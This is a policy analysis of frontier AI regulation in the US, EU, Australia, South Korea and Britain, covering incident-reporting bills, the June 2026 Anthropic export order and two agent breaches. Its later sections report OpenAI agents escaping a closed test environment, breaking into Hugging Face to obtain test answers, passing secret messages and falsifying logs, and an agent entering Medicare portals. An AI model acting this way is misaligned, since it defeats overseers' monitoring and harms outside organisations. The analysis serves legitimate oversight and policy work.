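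A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a new violation, so a company that hid a theft of weights for a year could in theory owe $365 million. Small frontier developers would also be liable. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and sue under the federal act, but states could no longer impose their own transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers. The bill would therefore pre-empt most of what California, New York and Illinois have passed.

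### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the narrower bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), whose text is dated 23 June. It would require reports and little else. It has no computing threshold. Instead, the Commerce Department would decide by regulation which models could seriously endanger national security or public safety, so it could cover a small but dangerous model and leave out a large harmless one. Developers would not know whether the law applied to them until the department issued the regulation.

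| | FRONTIER Act (proposed) | AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Every frontier developer | Developers that Commerce designates |
| Usual deadline | 72 hours | 7 days, or less if serious harm is imminent or continuing |
| Theft of weights | Any unauthorized access, alteration or copying | The same, plus attempts with a credible prospect of success |
| Model behaviour | Loss of control; deception of the developer that shows increased catastrophic risk | Attempts to evade oversight, resist shutdown or get unauthorized access |
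| Dangerous capabilities before any incident | Not reportable as such | Reportable for cyberattacks, weapons and the automation of AI research |
| Use of a report against the company | No limit | Barred, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation per day | $2 million per violation per day |

Moran's bill would require reports much earlier. It covers attempts, so a developer would have to report an agent that tried to break out even if the barrier held. Developers would not have to report behaviour that testers deliberately provoked unless it indicates how the model would behave in use. The bill also covers near misses, but only where luck or a third party prevented the harm. An attempt stopped by the developer's own safeguards is not a near miss, but it might still be reportable under another heading.

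The bill gives companies that report very broad protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in a civil or criminal case, and no federal, state or local authority could use it to regulate the company. The government could still act on the information to prevent danger, and anyone could still sue on evidence found elsewhere. But a hospital whose computers an agent had damaged would have to prove its case without the report, the most useful document. Unlike Australia's limited-use rule, the bill's protection covers crimes, and it benefits a company that may have caused the harm. Moran's choice makes sense if the government's main problem is that it doesn't know what goes on inside laboratories, but it is harder to defend once outsiders are regularly getting hurt.

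### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic received a letter from the government at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter ordered it to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Ghaffary and Eastland write in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the Commerce Department required the company to get permission before giving any foreign national access. The two accounts describe the same restriction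 if the company has no licence.

American users also lost access, although the order did not mention them. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). An address or payment card shows where a customer lives but does not establish their nationality. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone and left its older models running.

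In the negotiations that followed, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Fortune (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, that officials told Anthropic the restrictions would end once it had dealt with the government's security concerns. On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited number of trusted users, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls entirely. His letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for exports and for "deemed" exports, meaning access by foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

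### The government's account

The government has explained its position mostly in short statements and letters that reporters obtained. It said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users the capabilities of Mythos. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identified the partner as Amazon. In the government's view, Anthropic had unintentionally released a powerful cyberattack tool to the public, and foreign access to it endangered national security.

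When Commerce withdrew the controls, it referred to its evaluation of the models' current "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means that a product reaches someone who should not have it. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and to ensure "alignment across the US Government". Bove (2026) took this to mean alignment with American interests, but the words sound more like agreement among agencies. Lutnick's letter of 30 June noted that Anthropic had pledged to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models.

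### Anthropic's account

Anthropic said the letter of 12 June gave no details of the concern, and that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. The technique essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company complied but argued that such a finding should not lead to the recall of a product used, by its count, by hundreds of millions of people. It said the same standard, applied across the industry, would stop nearly all new releases.

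In its later post, Anthropic reported that when it tested Amazon's findings, less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too. The company nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. It reported that researchers at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

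Both accounts agree that Amazon found a bypass but differ on how useful it was to an attacker. Anthropic's tests are relevant evidence and fairly easy to repeat, since the other models were available, but the company ran them on its own product while its sales were stopped. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. If Anthropic is right, the order added very little security, because anyone who wanted those capabilities could have used a competitor's model. If the government knew of a more serious problem, it has not described it.

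### The likely legal basis

The government did not publish the order, its reasons or the law it relied on, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed out at the time. When the controls ended, Zafar (2026) still described them in the headline of *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* as "never explained" by Commerce. Anthropic eventually knew more than the public because it learned about the Amazon report.

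Just Security's analysts think the most likely legal basis for the June letter is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has sent these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chip equipment with customers in China. The letters are secret and often precede a public rule. The June letter applied to foreign nationals of every country, anywhere in the world, a breadth the analysts found unprecedented. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

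The order's basis in export law is questionable. Neither side mentioned weapons of mass destruction, and the vulnerabilities Anthropic described were ordinary software bugs. Fable's users receive its answers, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Export law traditionally covers goods, software and technical information, and Commerce's older guidance generally treated remote use of a computer as a service outside the rules. A court might still find that answers containing working attack code can be controlled technology. No court has decided the question in this case, because Anthropic negotiated instead of suing.

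Without the text, it is also unclear whether the letter applied to permanent residents of the United States. Ordinary export rules treat them much like citizens, but if the letter covered every "foreign national", as Anthropic wrote, it may have barred even those who work in American companies.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

Commerce had issued a public rule for frontier models before, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The "AI diffusion" rule would have required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful models to most of the world. It applied a threshold of 10^26 operations and exempted models whose weights were already freely available. Companies based in eighteen close allies could have received weights largely without a licence.

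That rule never took practical effect. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security). No comparable rule on weights has replaced it.

The 2025 rule covered copies of a model leaving American control. Such copies cannot be recalled, so requiring a licence made some sense. The 2026 order covered the use of a model that never left American control, so the company could still monitor that use, cut off a suspicious customer and change the safeguards overnight, as Anthropic eventually did. The rule also gave companies months of notice, a public threshold and an exemption for allies, and the order had none of these.

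### Speed, secrecy and intelligence

The June episode supports the argument that the executive branch can act fast. Three days after Fable's release a letter arrived, and the models went offline. No other authority has shown that it can act this quickly. The state acts contain no power to stop a release, and the Commission would first have to go through requests and evaluations. If a bypass had given criminals a tool for attacking hospitals, even a two-week delay could have been disastrous.

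Secrecy also has a purpose. Publishing a description of a working bypass would teach it to attackers. The government may also know from intercepted messages that a foreign service is using a model, and would lose the source by revealing this. But Commerce could have named its legal authority and the general standard it applied without revealing anything useful to adversaries. Anthropic published a rough description of the technique within hours.

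Some critics of the order do not oppose the power behind it. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, called the resolution good news but said the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", Paubox reported. Without a public standard, other developers couldn't tell which bypass would bring a similar letter or what to fix in advance.

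The treatment of Anthropic is the most awkward point for the government. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after a failed contract negotiation, and Anthropic was suing over it. Just Security notes speculation that the administration was targeting the company. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, which is some evidence against targeting, although this was a request and Anthropic received an order. There is no public evidence of motive, and a published standard would have made the question much less important.

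OpenAI agreed to the request, although it objected to such a process as a long-term default. The June executive order gave officials no power to compel it to agree, but a company that has just seen its rival lose two products in an evening may see little difference between a request and an order. Anthropic's commitments after the episode, which include earlier government access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, overlap with much of the voluntary framework. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes Anthropic's security commitments as made in exchange for an end to the licence requirement.

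The export order also did not match the danger the government described. It applied by nationality, so under its terms any American criminal could have kept using the bypass. The whole public lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, drafted three weeks after the controls ended, would replace such letters with a procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but without either in an emergency. The company could demand a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would require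 written findings and last 90 days, and it could be renewed. The penalty for violating an order could be $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill's procedure would answer several of the objections. Final orders would be public, apart from redactions, and Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days. A federal court in Washington could set a final order aside. The procedure would also be the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

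The bill's safeguards are weaker in the early weeks of an order, when they would have mattered most in June. A provisional order can last up to 45 days, during which the bill does not require the order to be published and a court can hear only constitutional objections. An order as short as the one against Anthropic, which ended after 18 days, could be over before a judge looked at the evidence.

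The exclusivity clause also has a gap. It applies only when an official acts because of an imminent catastrophic risk, defined in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. An official who cited the risk of diversion to a foreign power could argue that the clause didn't apply and use export law as before. Courts might reject that argument, but only if they knew that the official's real reason was catastrophic risk.

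### Users in allied countries

Anthropic's letter arrived at 10:21 p.m. in London. The order drew no distinction between allies and adversaries, so British customers lost the models at the same time as Chinese customers. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, but under the order its British staff could no longer use the model.

The order took effect on receipt, so no foreign hospital or bank had time to find a replacement. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might be using Fable without knowing it, through sales tools or programming software that automatically switch to the newest model. It advised them to find every such connection, which a foreign company could do only after the software had stopped working.

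In at least one case, allied users also regained access later than American ones. When Commerce eased the controls on 26 June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations, but on 30 June it was still working with the government to extend access to other partners, including those abroad. These were defenders Anthropic had already vetted. The June executive order has a similar limit, since it directs CISA to help American rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models.

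Neither bill would require Commerce to warn or consult a foreign government before cutting off that country's users. A foreign government has few means of objecting when the United States regulates an American company on American territory, where US jurisdiction is hardest to dispute.

In June, American customers lost access along with everyone else, so American businesses had a strong interest in a quick settlement. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to identify which users are foreign nationals. If developers learn to do the same, the next similar order could cut off only foreign nationals.

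## Countries that regulate developers based abroad

The fourth view is that any country where people use a frontier model may set conditions for its developer, wherever the developer is based. When the US Commerce Department cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June, those users' governments had no part in the decision. They have as little say when a developer in San Francisco secures its weights poorly or loses control of an agent. The EU already sets conditions for foreign developers. South Korea has a much milder law in force, Australia's government has announced a plan but no draft bill, and Britain has a leading testing institute but no statute on frontier AI.

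### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Schwab and colleagues give the fullest picture of what other countries had done by the summer of 2026. They selected twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, that host no frontier developer but can affect how companies deploy models through their market size, regional influence or regulatory activity. The sample extends beyond rich countries. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for providers in the sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members.

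The researchers read the legal texts themselves, including statutes, strategy papers and proposals, and classified each provision. They looked for rules on systemic risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibited conduct or capabilities, and serious incident reporting. When they confirmed that a jurisdiction had no provision on one of these subjects, they recorded that as a finding.

Sixteen of the twenty had provisions on at least three of these subjects and eleven on all four, but only five had more than one provision on each of the four. Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI, so a company may have to work out whether they apply to its model.

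Binding duties mostly fall on the companies that buy a model or build a service on it, as with the incident-reporting rules that governments added to older laws. Prohibitions address what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so most of them apply late. A ban on using a model to attack a bank takes effect once somebody has tried it, whereas a ban on supplying a model that can attack banks unaided could block the model's release.

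The study is a working paper, and the researchers are still revising the data, which they froze for this version on 30 July. The 22 percent figure gives a sentence in a strategy paper the same weight as an article in a statute, so it measures what governments have written rather than how much they control. The finding that only the EU requires developers to evaluate their models is more reliable, because a single counterexample would refute it and the researchers asked specialists in many of the jurisdictions to check their findings.

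### Australia's plan of November 2026

Australia would be the first exception if its parliament passed the government's proposal, which grew out of rules for data centres. On 15 July, in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, the government promised binding standards for large data centres, including a duty to underwrite their own new power supply, but listed no duties for frontier developers. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* (2026), a communiqué agreed with the state and territory leaders, says the government intends to legislate the standards in early 2027 and include conditions on AI training.

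By 18 September, the proposals also covered frontier model safety and the reporting of "rogue AI" incidents. The journalist cmwlsn (2026), in *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, was pleasantly surprised, since experts had been asking for this with little response. The public did not yet know that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for Medicare statistics in June. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the Prime Minister's office heard about it only on 19 September. The breach therefore probably strengthened an existing plan for compulsory reporting.

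On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and three ministers announced that the standards would include "strong mandatory safety and security protections". According to a joint statement quoted by iTnews, these will apply to "all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia". The government has not yet settled what most of the six duties mean. Some of the questions below are Piper Alderman's, and the others arise from the wording.

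| Announced duty | What is still undecided |
|---|---|
| Maintain security controls across all stages of development and deployment | Which controls, and against which attackers |
| Identify and manage serious risks | What counts as a serious risk |
| Allow independent evaluation of models | How much access evaluators get, and how the law protects trade secrets |
| Notify the government of incidents rapidly | What counts as an incident, and how many hours or days "rapidly" allows |
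| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | Whether a framework must meet a minimum standard |
| Respond to updated standards and rules | Who writes the updates, and how much notice companies get |

The government has not said which companies count as frontier companies either. Its announcement describes frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". This avoids the main weakness of a fixed compute threshold, which covers more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. But it is harder for a company to apply, because it can only guess whether it is at the cutting edge, while it can calculate whether it has passed 10^26 operations. A model could also drop out of the definition when a better one appears, without becoming any less dangerous.

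The phrase "wish to operate in Australia" could matter just as much, because it attaches duties to the company, while the EU's duties attach to a model that a company places on the EU market. If the drafters keep it, a developer that sells any product in Sydney might have to maintain security controls over a model it is still testing in California. That would close the most obvious gap in market-access conditions, which can miss models used internally, such as the experimental OpenAI model behind the agent that entered the Medicare portal. A developer that sold nothing in Australia would still be outside the law.

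A new regulator would enforce the duties and impose "significant penalties", including on companies that refuse independent checks. The Australian AI Safety Institute, which the government launched in early 2026, would do the testing, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, doubted that enough capable testers would be available, asking, "Where are those people in the plan?" The concern is fair, because the Institute is less than a year old and would have to judge models from laboratories that pay their engineers far more than a government can.

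The announcement did not include draft legislation, a start date or the size of any fines. A bill would reach parliament in 2027 under the government's timetable.

### The Rapid Review

On the day of the announcement, the government also published the 18 recommendations of its Rapid Review of the Medicare incident and accepted all of them. The Prime Minister's department ran the review with several other bodies, including the country's signals intelligence agency, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. Services Australia administers the portal that the agent entered, so it helped review its own incident. The government hasn't released the review itself, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Outsiders therefore can't check Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles's claim that the review found Australia's cybersecurity protections to be "really good".

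The third recommendation, the most relevant to developers, asks the government to consider compulsory, time-bound reporting of AI safety matters, including "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Misaligned behaviour means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, whether or not it injures anyone or breaks into anything. A duty drafted in those terms would be much broader than those in the American state acts, where most kinds of critical safety incident require harm. The fourth recommendation is to explore protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, modelled on Australia's existing limited-use rule for companies that volunteer information about cyberattacks.

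Accepting these recommendations commits the government to very little. Officials have agreed to consider a reporting rule and to explore protections, but the review itself creates no duty and sets no date for one (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The review is firmer about the government's own systems, proposing AI training for agency staff, stronger baseline defences and fewer systems open to the internet. By the end of 2026, the agencies responsible for national crisis plans should report how AI could change the hazards those plans cover. The Department of Home Affairs has separately ordered a stocktake, due by March, of government systems with weaknesses that an AI agent could exploit. These measures would help against any attacker and don't depend on a foreign company's cooperation.

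### A "failure to prevent" offence

The eighth recommendation is for the Attorney-General's Department to consider two criminal law options with the federal police and other agencies. One is criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation. The other is a standalone offence for a company whose model does harm that the company did not take "reasonable steps" to prevent.

A failure-to-prevent offence would not require proof of intent, as most computer-crime laws do. That requirement is a poor fit for cases where an agent escapes by accident. Tony Burke, the Home Affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Liability would instead depend on what the company did beforehand.

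Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since September 2024. A company commits it when an employee or other associate bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit, unless the company proves it had adequate procedures to prevent this. The wording suggested for AI seems to make the failure to take reasonable steps part of the offence, so prosecutors might have to prove that failure. This would be hard when nearly all the evidence is in the company's own records. The wording also leaves open who is "responsible for developing" a model. If a company publishes a model's weights and a stranger removes the safeguards, a court could hold either of them responsible.

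Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". The proposed offence applies to the company, so on its own it would mostly lead to another fine. When reporters asked Albanese whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws, he didn't answer directly.

### The parliamentary committee

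The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which the Australian parliament set up in August with members from both main parties, has been more specific than the government. It sent Albanese a letter of early advice on 12 October, and each of the six duties reflects a recommendation in that letter, according to Piper Alderman. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) describes two further proposals. The government would place independent experts inside leading AI companies, and security agencies would get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia.

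The condition on training gives Australia some leverage, but only over companies that want to train models there. The Rapid Review urges the government to encourage frontier companies to train models there. If the conditions deter them, the government could lose both the investment and the access.

The committee had published its final report by 24 November. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises the report's 46 recommendations, which do not change the law. For frontier laboratories, the committee wants active monitoring of risks, clear deadlines for reporting incidents, and independent evaluation and auditing. It describes evaluators with "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems and activities. This is much more access than in the EU, where outside evaluators generally get access to a model for a limited period. An evaluator with this access could notice a badly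 sealed test environment before an agent escaped from it.

The committee suggests that laboratories that train abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. This form of mutual recognition is sensible for a country that cannot put an inspector in every laboratory in California. But Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample had the power to act on what it found, and the American member of the network, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models only by agreement with the developers. Unless the institute in the developer's own country also gets employee-like access, the Australian rule would be much weaker for an American laboratory than for one that trains in Australia.

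The committee also wants to extend limited-use protection, which covers information that companies volunteer, to information that frontier companies must provide about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still conduct their own investigations. The announcement of 10 November does not mention limited-use protection, although the government has accepted the Rapid Review's recommendation to explore something similar. In the Medicare case, the victim was a government agency, so the state would have been restricting its own use of OpenAI's report. A private hospital might be less willing to have regulators accept such a restriction on its behalf.

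The committee recorded evidence that export controls and suppliers' decisions can cut off Australia's access to advanced models, even when the decision is made in a closely allied country, as Anthropic's customers found in June. It recommends that Australia build up its own capability, partly by adapting models whose weights are publicly available. That would reduce Australia's dependence on foreign developers, but the duties in the November plan would be hard to apply to those models because the company that published the weights no longer controls the copies.

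### The argument for conditions of entry

Supporters mainly argue that the harm occurs in countries that had no say in how the developer worked. "There needs to be clear guardrails to protect Australians," said Burke. Albanese called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable" and said "it can't be allowed to happen again". He also said its direct implications were minor, since the agent did not appear to have obtained anyone's personal details, but that "in other areas there might be more serious implications". His argument therefore relies more on the risk of future incidents than on the harm done in June.

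Supporters also say that voluntary notice comes too late. The ministers' joint statement called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". According to documents that Information Age describes, OpenAI's security team had recorded the June breach internally by 12 August, but the company did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. A duty to report within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach would have required notice nearly four weeks earlier.

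A reporting deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of a breach would not have shortened the other delays. Such a deadline does not cover the almost eight weeks between the breach and OpenAI's internal record of it. Services Australia took nearly 36 hours to start examining the email, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Australia therefore also needs a reporting office that reads its messages around the clock, and a duty on developers to monitor their agents.

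OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee in October that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. He had good reason to be conciliatory, since he was there to apologise and OpenAI must already report to the EU and California, so reporting to the Australian government as well would add little to its obligations. Still, his answer makes it harder for other developers to argue that a reporting duty is unworkable.

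The late notice is strong evidence for a reporting duty but has little bearing on most of the other five. The agent was running without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, which is a reason to require security controls during development. The incident does not show that a published framework would have made a difference.

### South Korea's Framework Act

South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust has been in force since 22 January 2026. It explicitly applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, so it bases jurisdiction on effects as well as territory.

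The Act's safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, about the same threshold as California's. A decree adds further tests, including how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and rights, so the Ministry of Science and ICT has some discretion over which systems are covered. The operator of a covered system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the ministry. Providers of generative AI models of any size must also tell users they are dealing with AI.

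These duties don't include outside testing, specific protection for model weights or a deadline for reporting individual incidents. Under the Act, a developer can assess a model's risks on paper without testing it, which is consistent with Schwab and colleagues' finding that only the EU requires evaluation.

Foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea if they have yearly revenue of 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), AI service revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily users in the country. The representative submits the safety results to the ministry, and if it breaks the relevant rules, the law treats the company as having broken them. The ministry thus has someone it can reach without the help of an American court, as the Commission does in the EU.

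Penalties under the Korean Act are very small. A company that fails to appoint a representative, or that ignores an order to correct a violation, can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). In New York, a developer that doesn't file its disclosure statement would owe that much after about three weeks. The ministry has also said it would not impose fines for at least the first year, to give companies time to adjust. The Act therefore tests whether large foreign developers will appoint representatives and submit paperwork when the fines for refusing are so small.

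### Britain's institute without a statute

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, was the first government body of its kind. It has tested unreleased models from the leading American laboratories, though no law entitles it to do so. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek legislation for the developers of the most powerful models, but by early December 2026 it had not introduced such a bill. The AI clause in the cybersecurity bill, which is still in Parliament, is the closest it has come.

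The House of Commons committee that called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in November found weaknesses in this voluntary arrangement. According to the Society for Computers & Law, developers assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the companies use different safety thresholds and each judges whether its own system meets them. Independent evaluators have no guaranteed access. Former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives that can discourage staff from raising concerns.

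The committee wants ministers to decide which risks are acceptable, the Institute to supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator to enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent verification of a developer's safety claims, delay or prohibit a model's deployment, and suspend a service. Keeping the Institute out of enforcement helps while developers give it access voluntarily, because a developer might stop cooperating with testers who could also ban its product. This separation would matter less if the Institute had a legal right of access.

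Developers would also have to reassess a high-risk system after a material change in its capabilities, safeguards or use. Finding a serious way around a model's safeguards, as the American government said it had in June, might count as such a change. Under the committee's proposal, a British regulator could then restrict the service in Britain without waiting for the American government to act. Today British officials could only ask the developer to act.

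The committee identifies a lack of adequate safeguards for models whose release cannot be reversed because the weights have been published or widely copied. A power to suspend a service does little against such models, so any check would have to come before release. Most of those releases will happen in other countries, which is partly why the committee also wants international rules. It asked ministers to publish, within three months, their objectives for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, including cooperation on model access and incident reporting and an assessment of options for a treaty. It insisted that seeking an agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

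## Whether existing duties covered the 2026 incidents

In 2026 several developers admitted that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Two of these cases, the breach of Hugging Face and the entry into an Australian Medicare portal, are publicly documented well enough to compare with the law. No law in the United States or Australia clearly required OpenAI to report either of them. The EU AI Act arguably required a report on the Hugging Face breach, though lawyers disagree, and it probably did not apply to the Australian case.

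### Hugging Face, July 2026

On 16 July Hugging Face, where developers publish models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that its own agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had been running an internal test of hacking ability, using agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. The agents got online through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

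OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, and they reported in late August. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a message board where they left each other secret messages. About 700 of them joined the attack, and agents falsified parts of their activity logs. The investigation covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked or how it handled the problem. It is therefore still unclear what OpenAI knew before July.

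### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

In June an OpenAI agent assigned to collect Australian public health data got into three government websites, including the Medicare statistics portal. It gathered public information and opened private files of general Medicare data, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* on the news aggregator HeadTopics.

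OpenAI found the breach in August but did not email the Australian government until 10 September. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier, which would have been a better opportunity to disclose it. Services Australia then took four days to investigate and alert the country's signals intelligence agency. OpenAI has since apologised. It admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own inquiry (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

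### The American state definition, element by element

Only California's act was in force, but the analysis should hold for the nearly identical definitions in New York and Illinois from January 2027.

The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, which rules out three of the four kinds of incident. One of these is loss of control, which counts only if somebody dies or is hurt, so a developer could lose control of hundreds of agents for days without having to report it under that heading.

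The remaining kind concerns a model that deceives its developer, and it has several elements. All of them must be present.

| Element | Reasons to think the breach met it | Reasons to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | Agents tried to pass the test with stolen answers and falsified some logs | They may simply have used every available means to finish the task |
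| It did so to get around the developer's controls or monitoring | The agents left a closed environment, and false logs make monitoring harder | The escape itself relied on a software flaw, which need not involve deception |
| No evaluation was designed to provoke the behaviour | The test measured hacking in a closed environment and did not include an attack on a real company | The agents were under evaluation, with their usual filters off |
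| The behaviour shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Hundreds of agents carried out an attack together without human direction | Financial harm was limited, and mass injury was a long way off |

Arnold and Llerena published their analysis within days of the disclosure, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden anything. The later finding about falsified logs makes deception much easier to show. It helps less to show a material increase in catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena think is the hardest element to satisfy. Nearly every improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential damage somewhat, so "materially" has to mean more than that, but the act doesn't specify how much more. A company's lawyer could therefore reasonably advise that the breach was not reportable.

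California's officials took the same view. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR and Redwood reported about two weeks later, but the office did not publicly change its position. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair reading of the act, but the breach was not a routine incident. According to Fischer and Presta, no breakout by an AI agent had clearly met the state definition by the end of November.

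Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the definition requires a developer to report an event only if it shows a greater risk of catastrophe, but officials need the information in the report to decide whether the event shows such a risk.

California's legislature deliberately narrowed the definition. The State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists an amendment that limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The San Francisco Public Press reported at the time that New York's bill would have required reports of hacking with only a potential for serious harm, but New York dropped that requirement when it adopted most of California's text. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. He is running for Congress, and no court or agency ever interpreted SB 1047.

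### A serious incident under the AI Act

The EU's Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines for cybersecurity breaches and for harms taken from the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The Hugging Face breach does not fit easily within that definition. The European Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines are not binding.

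By signing the Code, OpenAI accepted the five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, which left it less room to argue. It told the Commission about the incident before announcing it publicly on 21 July. That report was on time if OpenAI had only just identified its agents as the attackers, but very late if the irregular activity in May had already given it reason to suspect a breach of somebody's systems.

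The Commission has drafted more detailed guidance on what makes an incident serious, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that the draft covers high-risk systems, such as AI that helps run a power grid, and not the duty of model developers. Under the draft, whether property damage is serious depends partly on whether it is permanent (Taylor Wessing, 2025). By that standard, a platform that can fix the vulnerability and restore its systems within days may not have suffered serious harm.

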